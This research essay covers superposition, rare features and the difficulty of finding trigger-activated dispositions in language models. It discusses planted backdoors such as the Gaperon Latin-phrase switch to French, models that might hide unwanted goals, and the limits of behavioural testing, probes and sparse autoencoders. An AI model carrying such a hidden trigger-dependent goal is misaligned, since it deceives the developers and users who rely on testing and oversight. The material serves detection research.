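# Superposition, rare features and the difficulty of isolating context-dependent dispositions in neural networks

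## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A language model can have a tendency that shows only in some situations. Researchers deliberately built one into the Gaperon models, a family of English-French language models. These models continue an English prompt in English unless it ends with the invented Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", which makes them continue in French. A second, similar phrase switches them to German. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) searched for the mechanism inside these models and reported that the switch works up to 99% of the time.

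A tendency like this is a context-dependent disposition, and the phrase or situation that sets it off is its trigger. Someone who did not know the Gaperon phrases could use the models for years and never see the switch. The switch is harmless, but a model could in principle have a goal that its developers never wanted and that stays hidden in the same way. By one line of reasoning, such a goal would be hard to find by examining the network's internals. Small trained networks store rarely active features in shared dimensions, which is called superposition. A goal that operates only in rare situations would then be stored this way too, and would be among the hardest things in the model to isolate. This reasoning sounds plausible, but it combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

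### How far testing from the outside goes

The reason to examine a network's internals is that finding a rare behaviour by testing can take a very large number of trials. If a behaviour occurs with probability p on each trial, the chance that it never occurs in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Pushing that chance below 5% takes about 3/p trials (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded). A one-in-a-thousand behaviour therefore needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a one-in-a-million behaviour about three million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. In a billion queries, a one-in-a-million behaviour occurs about a thousand times.

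Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model receives in use. A trigger can work like a password. If it consists of three words picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are roughly 10^14 possible phrases, far too many to cover with random prompts.

Jones and colleagues get more out of a small sample by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour, instead of recording only whether the behaviour appeared. This probability may be far below 1% and still above zero. They take the ten highest values in the sample, apply a double logarithm, and fit a straight line against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then extend the line to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to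 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method also did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and resisting shutdown.

They tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A worse problem for triggers is that the fitted line is informative only about behaviour whose probability rises gradually from query to query. If a disposition stays entirely off until one exact phrase appears, the ten highest scores in a sample without that phrase contain no information about it.

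Later methods estimate rare behaviours from fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes building unsafe versions of a model, in which harmful outputs are common, and using them to estimate how common such outputs are in the original. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities around one in 10,000, whereas seeing even one such output directly would take about 30,000 samples. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, multiply conditional probabilities across a series of increasingly severe events, using as few as 200 evaluations. They studied runaway length and repetition, which vary by degree, and they warn against reading their probabilities as rates in deployment. All these methods require the tester to name the behaviour first, which an analyst looking for an unknown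 disposition cannot do.

### Features as overlapping directions

A model's weights contain its dispositions whether or not a trigger ever appears, which is the attraction of looking inside. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted confidence that a model will never "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate", and the most promising route they saw was to identify and list every feature in it. A complete list would allow claims about the whole model, including claims about dangers that nobody had thought to look for. They expected the list to include deception, since a model that represents the world has to represent deception too. The useful claim would be the subtler one that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits.

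A feature here is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Each layer of the network turns its input into a list of numbers called the activation vector. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of these vectors, so a feature active at strength 2 adds twice its direction vector to the activation vector.

In a layer with only two numbers, feature A might have the direction (1, 0) and feature B the direction (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Projecting the activation vector onto B's direction gives a readout of B's strength. If only B is active, at strength 1, the readout is correctly 1. But if only A is active at that strength, the readout for B is 0.6 even though B is absent, a false signal called interference.

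With two features in two dimensions, a readout can avoid interference. A readout along (0, 1) ignores A completely and still picks up 0.8 from B. This no longer works with a third feature that has its own direction, because the readout would have to be at right angles to two different lines, which is impossible in a plane. Superposition is the general case, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

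Training can produce superposition because features that are rarely active can share a dimension with few errors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a minimal example in which two features share a single dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. A readout that takes positive values for the first feature and negative values for the second is correct whenever at most one of them is active. It fails when both are active, because they cancel to zero. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, this happens on one input in 10,000.

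One of the two main tools for reading features back from activations is the probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a property chosen in advance. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout of the shared dimension captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while the nonlinear readout captures nearly all of it. A linear probe can therefore score poorly even when the feature is present.

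A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a large learned list of directions. Each entry, called a latent, is a candidate for a feature of the model. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, write the reconstruction as

x ≈ x₀ + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where x is the activation vector, x₀ a fixed offset, dᵢ the direction of latent i and fᵢ(x) its strength, which is zero for most latents on any one input. In the two-number layer, A and B both active at strength 1 give the vector (1.6, 0.8). An SAE with both directions on its list can rebuild this from two entries. If B is missing from the list, the best it can do is 1.6 of A, which overstates A and leaves (0, 0.8) unexplained. The unexplained part is the reconstruction error.

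Superposition also makes it hard to compile a complete list of features. Without it, an analyst could sometimes read the features directly from individual neurons, or else find one feature's direction, remove it from the activations, and look for the next in what remained. Elhage and colleagues point out that this procedure fails when directions overlap. In the same example, removing everything along A also removes part of B, which shrinks from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), and every further removal damages the features not yet found.

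### The four steps

Spelled out, the pessimistic reasoning goes like this:

1. Networks store rare features in shared dimensions.
2. Context-dependent dispositions are rare features.
3. Shared storage makes a feature harder to isolate, and the rarer the feature, the harder it gets.
4. So context-dependent dispositions are the hardest things to isolate.

Parts of this argument have support from interpretability researchers. Chris Olah suggested in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that features rarer than some level may be effectively impossible to resolve, and that these may be the vast majority of features. Muhamed and colleagues report that SAEs struggle with rare concepts, and they list detecting deception among the uses for a better method. Olah added that rare features are less important because they are uncommon. That may be true of their effect on the training loss, but a disposition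 that almost never operates could still matter a great deal to the people it affects.

The claim about storage is the easiest to check, because researchers can calculate when sharing a dimension lowers the loss and can train small networks on synthetic data whose features they chose. One such experiment shows that rarity favours sharing only up to a point, beyond which the network leaves the feature out. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five equally frequent features in two dimensions, and the features formed a regular pentagon. As the researchers made one feature rarer, the others spread into its space, and eventually the network stopped representing it. A very rare disposition may therefore be missing from a network rather than hidden in it.

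Whether a disposition is a rare feature at all is much less clear. A feature is active on a given input, whereas a disposition is a tendency to produce a behaviour if a trigger appears. Gaperon, an English-French model, rarely recognises the Latin trigger phrase but routinely produces French, and Antoun and colleagues describe the trigger as redirecting language machinery that the model already has. The relevant evidence comes from work on how networks carry out conditional computations, and from dispositions that arose in training without anyone planting them. The trigger for such unplanted dispositions may be a broad kind of situation with no fixed wording.

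Superposition is only one possible reason that rare features are hard to isolate. An SAE may miss a feature because the feature's direction overlaps with others, or because the feature hardly ever appeared in the SAE's training data. Experiments on language models can separate these causes. Muhamed and colleagues trained an SAE further on text from a chosen subject and found that it captured more of that subject's rare concepts. They did not change the language model, so the overlap between its directions stayed the same. At least part of the difficulty therefore came from a lack of examples in the SAE's original training data.

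The argument concludes that context-dependent dispositions are the hardest to isolate, but that depends on what they are compared with. If a disposition has a sharp trigger, an analyst who knows the trigger can compare triggered and untriggered inputs, which isn't possible for a disposition that operates all the time. Planted dispositions make the best test because the researchers who planted them know the right answer, but the result may depend heavily on whether the people searching for them also know the trigger.

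### Rare in which data?

Much of the argument's apparent force comes from the word "rare", which changes its meaning between the steps.

A feature's rarity in training determines how much the network gains from representing it, and so whether the feature gets its own dimension, shares one, or is not represented. In preliminary experiments, Antoun and colleagues tested Apertus, another model family, whose training data included only 50 conversations with a trigger for responding in German, each repeated twice. The released models did not respond to the trigger reliably. The researchers consider the small number of examples a plausible explanation.

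Discovery depends on a different frequency, which is how often the feature is active in the analyst's sample. Probes and SAEs learn from activations, where a feature appears only when it is active. An analyst who uses an SAE instead of behavioural tests therefore still needs the trigger to appear in the text that the SAE learns from. The analyst can change this frequency, unlike the one in the model's training history. For the same Gaperon models, Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on data in which triggered examples made up about 0.02%, about 1%, or none. But an analyst must already suspect something to know which text to add.

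Rarity in use is the p in the 3/p calculation, so it determines how much behavioural testing is needed, but it can differ from the other two kinds of rarity. Someone who plants a trigger can repeat it thousands of times in training and choose a phrase that no ordinary user will ever type. Training then favours representing the trigger well, while a tester has almost no chance of encountering it. In that case, the trigger's rarity in use is not evidence that the network stores it in heavy superposition with other features.

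### Detect, identify, control

"Isolating" a disposition can refer to three levels of success. Detecting it means distinguishing inputs that trigger it from those that don't, and a probe and some labelled examples may be enough for this. Identifying it means finding its direction without labelled examples, which a complete list of features would require. Controlling it means changing the behaviour by intervening on that direction.

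Success at one grade does not guarantee success at another. In one of the Gaperon SAEs, a single latent separated French-triggered prompts from the rest without error. Yet when Antoun and colleagues switched off the selected latents, the models still changed to French, and steering with those latents produced French on only 1% of ordinary English prompts. Shi and colleagues use a finer scale, with six levels of claim from the statistical presence of a feature to an account of the computation that predicts new cases. They note that a feature's value can be readable even when nobody could recover the underlying directions from the activations alone.

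Someone auditing an unfamiliar model may not face the problems in order of difficulty. An auditor who knows the trigger can generate triggered prompts and go straight to detection and control, but one who does not has nothing to label and must start with identification.

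## The mathematics of when a rare feature shares a dimension

For a very small network, it is possible to calculate by hand whether storing a rare feature in a shared dimension lowers the training loss. The network that Elhage and colleagues used takes a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Feature i is zero except with probability pᵢ, its activation frequency, and when it is active, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

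h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The transposed matrix Wᵀ projects h back onto each of these directions, b adds an adjustable constant to each readout, and the function ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average, over the training inputs, of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, meaning how much an error of a given size adds to the loss each time it happens. Frequency and importance are set separately, so a feature can be both very rare and very important. Elhage and colleagues mostly gave all features the same frequency. Later toy models vary the frequency. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), frequency and importance each fall off as a power of the feature's rank.

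### Benefit and interference

The role of the ReLU becomes clear if we first take it away. For a purely linear network whose features all vary equally and independently, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks and write the loss as

L ~ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum expresses the benefit of representing features: a feature contributes nothing to it if its direction has length 1, and its full importance Iᵢ if its direction has length zero. The second sum is the cost of interference, which grows with the overlap between directions.

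In this linear network, sharing never pays. With two features in one dimension, let s and t be the squared lengths of their directions. The loss is then

I₁(1 − s)² + I₂(1 − t)² + (I₁ + I₂)st

If we replace both importances with the smaller one, I, we can only lower this expression, which then simplifies to I[1 + (1 − s − t)²]. This is at least I, the loss from dropping the less important feature and giving the other the whole dimension. A separately trained linear readout doesn't help either. Shi and colleagues show that if d independent features of equal variance share m dimensions, every linear readout leaves a total error of at least d − m times that variance. A network can reach this minimum by storing m features perfectly and ignoring the rest.

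With linear sharing, a common feature disturbs the readout of a rare one whenever the common feature is active, even if the rare one is absent. The ReLU can remove this disturbance. If feature 1 is active alone and its direction points away from that of feature 2, the false signal in the readout for feature 2 is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, the correct value. The overlap then causes an error only when both features are active together.

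### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues compared three ways of putting two equally frequent features into one dimension: storing only the first (W = [1, 0]), storing only the second (W = [0, 1]), or storing both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]). The calculation below extends their comparison to features with different frequencies.

If the network drops feature 2, it reproduces feature 1 exactly and can only offer a constant guess for feature 2. The best guess is the average, p₂/2. The remaining squared error is the variance of feature 2, which is the average of its square, p₂/3, minus the square of its average, p₂²/4. Multiplied by importance, the cost is

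I₂(p₂/3 − p₂²/4)

Dropping feature 1 costs I₁(p₁/3 − p₁²/4), by the same reasoning.

If the network stores the features as opposites, with b at zero, the single stored number is h = x₁ − x₂. Both readouts are exact as long as at most one feature is active. Suppose both are active and x₁ is larger. The readout for feature 1 is x₁ − x₂, which is too small by x₂, and the readout for feature 2 is zero, which is also too small by x₂. In general both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers is 1/6, and two independent features are active together with probability p₁p₂, so the cost is

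p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6

Now let feature 1 be active on a tenth of inputs and feature 2 on one in 10,000. Dropping feature 2 costs about 0.0000333·I₂, and storing the two as opposites costs about 0.00000167·(I₁ + I₂). Sharing is therefore better than dropping feature 2 as soon as feature 2 is more than about 1/19 as important as feature 1. Its own frequency hardly affects this cut-off. Both the benefit of storing feature 2 and the cost of doing so are proportional to p₂, and once that factor cancels, the condition is

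I₂/I₁ > p₁/(2 − p₁ − 1.5p₂)

where the last term is negligible for any rare feature.

For feature 2 to get a dimension of its own, the network would have to drop feature 1, which would add about 0.0308·I₁ to the loss. This is worth doing only if feature 2 is more than about 18,500 times as important as feature 1. The general condition is I₂/I₁ > (2 − 1.5p₁)/p₂ − 1, so the cut-off rises roughly in proportion to 1/p₂ as feature 2 becomes rarer.

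| Frequency of feature 2 (feature 1 at 0.1) | Relative importance needed for sharing | Relative importance needed for its own dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/17.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 1/18.9 | 184 |
| 0.0001 | 1/19 | about 18,500 |
| 0.000001 | 1/19 | about 1.85 million |

In this small case, a feature's rarity has little bearing on whether the network should store it, but a rare feature that is stored will very likely share its dimension.

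Arrangements other than these three are possible. In a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the expected loss exactly for two equally frequent features without the constants b. He found that the best weights can differ in size from those in the three arrangements. When both features are common and important, the best solution can point them in the same direction. For the rare feature in the example, allowing its direction to be shorter than 1 moves the cut-off for storage from 1/19 to about 1/22, and p₂ still cancels.

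Independence is a stronger assumption. To relax it, let c be the probability that feature 1 is active given that feature 2 is. For a rare feature 2, the condition for sharing becomes I₂/I₁ > c/(2 − c). When c is 0.1, the threshold is again 1/19. If the two features never occur together, sharing adds no loss, so any importance above zero is enough. If feature 1 is always active when feature 2 is, feature 2 has to be at least as important as feature 1. The best feature for a rare feature to share a dimension with is therefore one that tends to be absent when the rare feature is active, even if it is quite common otherwise.

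### When the feature's own frequency matters after all

The cancellation of p₂ requires the direction opposite feature 1 to be free. Suppose instead that four common features already fill a plane as two pairs of opposites, at right angles to each other. Any fifth direction will overlap positively with at least one of the four. If all five features are equally important, adding the fifth without moving the others harms their readouts more than storing it helps. The common features could move, but they would then add false signals to each other's readouts whenever they are active. This interference doesn't shrink as the fifth feature becomes rarer, but the benefit of storing that feature does. This is a reason to expect the result of the pentagon experiment, where the network eventually stopped representing the feature that the researchers made rarer. The network could still represent a rare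 fifth feature if it were much more important than the others.

Weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks the weights a little at every step, has a similar effect. It acts on a feature's direction whether or not the feature occurs, so its penalty doesn't shrink with p₂ either. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a close relative of the toy model on 1,000 features with frequencies proportional to 1/rank. With strong weight decay, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, favouring the most frequent, and ignored the rest. With the same feature frequencies but weak or negative decay (which pushes every direction towards length 1), it represented nearly all the features, with overlaps. Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open language models and concluded that these are in the second situation,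 which they call strong superposition.

Networks store a rare feature in a shared dimension only if the feature is important enough relative to the features it would disturb, and if its benefit outweighs any drawbacks that don't depend on how often it occurs.

### The fourth-moment condition

The two-feature calculation depends on one particular network, so it helps to have a second model with an exact solution. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analysed a network that has to compute something from its features instead of merely rebuilding them. The target is a single number, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the network has fewer squaring units than there are features. All features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The expected loss again has a term for benefit and a term for interference:

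(κ − 1) Σ (|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The number κ is the kurtosis, which for a feature with mean zero and variance one is the average of its fourth power. It is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally far from it. For a bell curve, κ is 3 and both terms have a weight of 2, so they are equally weighted, as in the linear network. When κ is 3 or less, Scherlis and colleagues find an all-or-nothing solution, in which the most important features each get a full dimension and the network ignores the rest.

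When kurtosis (κ) is above 3, representing features well matters more than avoiding interference, and features start to share dimensions. A feature gets a fraction of a dimension if its importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ is a cut-off that depends on how many features compete for how many dimensions. Features below this range get no dimension, and those above it get a full one. If a feature is active with probability p, and uniformly distributed around zero when active, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), so sharing becomes possible when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.01 the kurtosis is 180, and the most important feature that shares can be about 90 times as important as the least important one. At p = 0.0001 the ratio is about 9,000.

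This agrees with the two-feature calculation on the direction of the effect, but it doesn't cover the case of one rare feature among common ones, because all features in the model have the same distribution and become rarer together. Keeping the variance at one also makes rare features strong when they are active. A feature active on one input in 10,000 takes values up to about 173, whereas no feature exceeds 1 in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues.

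The cut-off at which a feature gets its own dimension varies greatly between models. Scherlis and colleagues derive formulas in which, with six features in three dimensions, one feature gets a full dimension once it is 2.5 times as important as the others, however sparse the features are. When they trained the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues at the same size, they found that a feature could still be in superposition when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. The figure of 18,500 therefore applies only to its own example and can't be used to estimate the cut-off in a language model.

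### How many rare features fit

Nothing so far limits how many features can crowd into a layer. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements, supplies such a limit. To recover every list of n numbers in which at most k differ from zero, a layer needs a width m of order

k log(n/k)

With a million features, of which at most ten are active at once, k log(n/k) is about 115 (using natural logarithms). The width needed is some constant multiple of this. Adding another million features raises the figure by only about 7 if still at most ten are active at once.

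The number of simultaneously active features matters so much because their directions add together in the activation vector. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly. But when all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is the same as for an input with no features, so no readout can distinguish the two inputs.

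Elhage and colleagues applied the limit to their toy model. If each of n features is active on a fraction p of inputs, about pn of them are active at once, and the required width is of order n·p·log(1/p). This width grows in proportion to the number of features, so a layer cannot hold exponentially many features of a fixed frequency. Up to a constant, the width per feature, p·log(1/p), is about 0.23 for features active on a tenth of inputs and about 0.0009 for features active on one in 10,000, so a layer can hold many more features when they are rare.

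The theorem behind this assumes that the network reconstructs every sparse input closely and that W roughly preserves the lengths of sparse inputs. Neither assumption holds for a trained network that drops some of its features. The limit is on how much a layer could hold, and the loss determines how much of that capacity training uses.

### Recovery depends on the readout

The figure k log(n/k) also depends on a decoder powerful enough to search for the sparsest list of features consistent with the activation vector. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that a single fixed linear readout needs a width of nearly k² instead of k, up to logarithmic factors. For ten active features out of a million, k² log n is about 1,400, compared with 115 for the sparse search. This is the width needed for accuracy on every allowed combination of features, and a linear readout may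 need less if it only has to be accurate on average.

The same gap appears with only two features. In the example from Shi and colleagues, each feature is either on or off, and both are on with the same frequency p. The linear readout captures only half of each feature's variance, while the ReLU readout captures a share 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 99% at p = 0.01.

That limit of one half holds only for equal frequencies, and the linear result is much worse for a rare feature paired with a common one. A linear readout of h = x₁ − x₂ can explain a share of feature 2's variance equal to that variance divided by the sum of both features' variances. With frequencies of 0.1 for feature 1 and 0.0001 for feature 2, this share is about 0.1%. Nearly all the variation in h is due to feature 1, so an analyst who fitted a straight line would conclude that the layer contains almost no information about feature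 2. Yet the ReLU readout of h explains about 95% of feature 2's variance, and the other 5% is lost when both features are active.

A probe works well as a classifier here because it only has to detect feature 2, not estimate its strength. The number h is negative only if feature 2 is active, so a probe that classifies feature 2 as present whenever h is below zero never gives a false alarm. It misses feature 2 only when feature 1 is also active and at least as strong, which happens in 5% of feature 2's occurrences. The separation would be less clean in a layer with thousands of overlapping features, but if labelled examples are available, it is still worth trying a threshold as well as a linear fit.

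These figures bear on the claim that shared storage makes a feature harder to isolate the rarer it gets. In the two-feature network, the overlap does not get worse as feature 2 becomes rarer. Once feature 2 is rare and important enough for sharing at full length, its direction is −1 whether it occurs on one input in a hundred or one in a million. The ReLU readout explains about 95% of its variance at both frequencies, because the limiting factor is how often feature 1 is active. Examples of feature 2 do become scarcer, however. At a frequency of one in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no occurrence of feature 2. Every h in such a sample is zero or positive, so the sample contains no evidence that the negative half of the line is used. This difficulty comes from feature 2's rarity in the analyst's sample and would exist even if the feature had a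 dimension to itself.

### What this implies for a trigger

To apply the calculation to a context-dependent disposition, let feature 2 be the presence of its trigger. The loss is an average over training inputs, so p₂ is the trigger's frequency in training, not in use. The importance I₂ depends on how much worse the model's predictions become when the network fails to register a trigger that is present.

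For a planted trigger like the Latin phrase in the Gaperon models, that importance is probably high. In the training examples, the text switches to French after the phrase, so a network that misses the phrase will get the language wrong at the switch. The toy model therefore predicts that the network will tend to store the trigger, even if it makes up a minute part of the training data, and to store it in a dimension shared with other features. The trigger could share well with a feature that appears only in computer code, but poorly with a feature for English text, which would be active almost every time the trigger is because the phrase comes at the end of English prompts. This prediction covers only the network's most efficient way to recognise the phrase. Producing the switch to French takes further computation, which the toy model doesn't include.

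If the trigger never occurred in training, p₂ is zero, so storing it brings no benefit and sharing a dimension causes no interference. In the two-feature network, W = [1, 0] and W = [1, −1] then have exactly the same loss, and weight decay would favour dropping the feature. If the trigger did occur but made no difference to the correct output, its importance is zero. Storing it as the opposite of feature 1 then brings no benefit and still disturbs feature 1 whenever both are active, so dropping it gives a lower training loss. Training therefore rewards a network for storing a trigger only if registering it improved the output on some training examples.

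A model may still respond to a trigger that never appeared in training, but only by generalising, which happens when the new input activates something the network learned from other inputs. Suppose that developers train a model to answer differently when a prompt mentions a date after 2030, using examples from 2031 to 2035. The model may well do the same for 2040 if it learned to represent "a date after 2030" or "a date in the future". Whether that representation shares dimensions with others depends on how often it was active in training and how much it mattered there. It could be a common feature that shares little with others, even though the input that triggers the behaviour never appeared in training.

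## What small trained networks do with rare features

Training does not always reach the arrangement with the lowest loss, so Elhage and colleagues also trained the toy model and examined its weights. Their main runs had 20 features and five dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, and all 20 had the same activation frequency, which the researchers lowered from run to run. The length of a feature's direction showed whether the network had stored the feature (a length near 1) or dropped it (near 0). The direction's overlap with those of other features showed whether the feature shared its dimension.

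When every feature was active on every input, the network represented each of the five most important features in its own dimension and did not store the other 15. When features were active less often, it stored more than five. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, while the most important ones still had their own. When features were active least often, all the stored features shared dimensions. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions followed the same pattern. Networks with five dimensions but no ReLU stored only the five most important features, however often features were active.

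The researchers also trained networks with two features and one dimension, ten networks for each combination of frequency and relative importance. Depending on the combination, the networks dropped the less valuable feature or stored the two in opposite directions, much as the calculated losses predict. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

In all these runs, the features became rarer together. The runs therefore show that a network shares dimensions when its inputs are sparse overall, but not what happens when one feature is rare among common ones, as a disposition with an unusual trigger would be. Within each 20-feature run, the features differed only in importance, so rarity can't explain why only some of them shared dimensions.

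### One rare feature among common ones

In the pentagon experiment, Elhage and colleagues changed the frequency of just one of five features that a network represented in a plane. All five were equally important and at first active on 5% of inputs. When the researchers made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the network stopped representing it, and the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposites formed by the four common features.

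The losses of the pentagon and the two pairs each change smoothly with the rare feature's frequency, but the best arrangement switches suddenly where the two loss curves cross. As the frequency falls past that point, the network goes from storing the rare feature with a clear direction to not storing it at all.

However, training often missed the best arrangement, so the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the version with the lowest loss. A single training run could give a different result, and whether a network represents a feature near the threshold may depend partly on its random starting weights.

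### Ten thousand features

The result for five features in a plane could be peculiar to such a small case. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features. In their main runs, each feature was active on one input in 200, so an input had 50 active features on average. They varied the width of the layer and started every feature with a direction of length 1. They used no weight decay, so any feature that disappeared did so because dropping it lowered the loss.

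In narrow layers, the features split into two groups. One group kept directions of substantial length, and the directions of the other group shrank almost to zero, even though all 10,000 features had the same frequency and importance. The stored features still outnumbered the dimensions. As the layer widened, the stored group grew until it included every feature. The width at which this happens is of order

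E log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features and n the total number. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the expression is about 265 with natural logarithms, and the networks stored all the features at widths of 350 and above. Compressed sensing gives the same expression for the width needed to recover sparse lists, but here it marks the point at which storing everything becomes worthwhile in training.

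Guo and colleagues then made the frequencies unequal. The feature of rank i was active with a frequency proportional to 1/i^ε, and ten features were active on average. Narrow layers were more likely to store the more frequent features, and the rarest were stored last as the layer widened. Greater inequality also raised the width needed to store every feature. At ε = 0.2, one of their main settings, the most common feature is only about six times as frequent as the rarest, so even modest differences in frequency affected the order in which features were stored.

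### Why frequency did not cancel

In the two-feature calculation, the rare feature's frequency cancelled because the ReLU removed all interference unless both features were active. But in a layer with thousands of overlapping directions, a feature overlaps positively with many others, and their activity can make it appear active when it isn't. A feature active on one input in 200 is absent from 99.5% of inputs, and a feature active on one in a million is absent from nearly all of them. If the two readouts are equally exposed to interference, false activations add almost the same error for both features, while the benefit of storing the rarer one is 5,000 times smaller.

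The loss that Guo and colleagues derive for a single stored feature of frequency p has this form:

(1 − p) × (error from false activations) + p × (error when the feature is active)

Dropping the feature instead costs roughly p times the average square of its strength.

The network can partly prevent false activations by making the constant b in the feature's readout more negative, so that the readout stays at zero until the signal exceeds a cut-off. This also weakens the correct signal, but only on inputs where the feature is active, so it does little harm overall when the feature is rare. In the trained networks, rarer features did have more negative constants.

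For equally frequent features and weak interference, the derived best cut-off is about √(2 ln(1/p)) times the typical size of the interference, where p is the fraction of inputs on which a feature is active. For a feature active on one input in 200, that is about 3.3 times. If the formula also holds for a single rare feature, the cut-off for one active on one input in a million is about 5.3 times, so a 5,000-fold drop in frequency raises the cut-off by only about 60%. In a wide layer with little interference, the feature's usual strength may still be well above the cut-off, making the feature worth storing. In a narrow layer, the cut-off can remove most of the correct signal, and the network drops rare features first.

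### Features that occur together

The features in these experiments were independent of one another, but a trigger usually has a typical context. In the Gaperon models, for example, the trigger phrase comes at the end of English prompts. Elhage and colleagues studied dependence between features by training networks on sets of features that were always active together, and on sets in which only one feature could be active at a time.

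Networks with enough dimensions placed features that occurred together at right angles. Networks with fewer dimensions placed these features close together, and those with fewer still merged them into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. In a larger network with two sets of co-occurring features, the features within each set were nearly at right angles, although the network stored more features in total than it had dimensions.

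This suggests that an analyst could get around superposition by collecting activations only from a trigger's usual context, where the active features may hardly overlap. Simple methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, could then isolate the trigger in this sample, even though superposition makes them unreliable on general text.

Elhage and colleagues raised this possibility but argued that it would not be enough for safety. Useful claims about a model's safety have to hold for all inputs, including those unlike the training data, and an analysis of one narrow context doesn't cover the others. This objection is convincing against any claim that a model has no dangerous disposition, because nobody can collect inputs from the context of a trigger they don't know about. It is weaker when an analyst already knows the trigger and only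 wants to detect the disposition in that context.

Intervening is riskier, even when the trigger is known, because removing the trigger's direction throughout the model could damage overlapping features that never appear in the analyst's sample.

In the experiments, the features in each set always occurred together, whereas a real trigger's context usually occurs without the trigger. The two-feature calculation still favours keeping the trigger and its context apart in that case, but the experiments did not cover it.

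Merging could matter more for the parts of a trigger. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks on six features in three pairs, with both members of a pair always active together. When the features were rare, the network arranged them in a hexagon with partners side by side. As the features became more frequent, the partners merged until the network stored only the combination of each pair. If the words of a trigger phrase never occur apart, a network could similarly represent the whole phrase with one direction, and an analyst looking for a separate direction for each word would find none.

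### Single training examples as features

The experiments above drew fresh inputs throughout training. Real training data are finite, and a rare feature may appear only a few times. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the toy model on fixed sets of examples. The data had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, and the model had only two dimensions in most runs.

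With few training examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the examples' activation vectors formed a regular polygon. The network had memorised each example as though it were a feature. With many examples, the network stored five of the actual features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. At intermediate dataset sizes, neither pattern was clear, and the error on new inputs temporarily rose as the researchers added data, an effect known as double descent.

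Memorised examples suit superposition well. A network that has memorised many passages of text normally processes only one of them at a time, so the directions that represent them can overlap without much harm. A disposition that depends on one exact input would suit superposition for the same reason.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who commented on the work of Henighan and colleagues, asked how much data a network needs before it learns the actual features. His two-dimensional networks learned them once each feature had appeared about ten times, across a range of frequencies. The pattern was less clean with more dimensions, so ten is not a general threshold. But the result shows that the number of occurrences can matter separately from the frequency, since even a very rare feature occurs many times in a large enough data set.

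Jermyn also repeated individual examples in a set of 30,000. An example that appeared two or three times made no difference. One that appeared five times replaced one of the five stored features, even though each of those features appeared about 30 times in the data.

Jermyn's rough estimate of the benefits explains why. Memorising an example improves the reconstruction of all its active features, about ten here. Five copies therefore give a benefit of about 5 × 10 = 50 units, compared with 30 for a feature that appears 30 times. Two or three copies give only 20 to 30. So a rare input can displace a more frequent feature if each occurrence matters enough, as it might for a trigger that changes everything the model writes afterwards. By the same estimate, the number of copies needed grows in proportion to the size of the data set, so the same few copies have less influence in a larger one.

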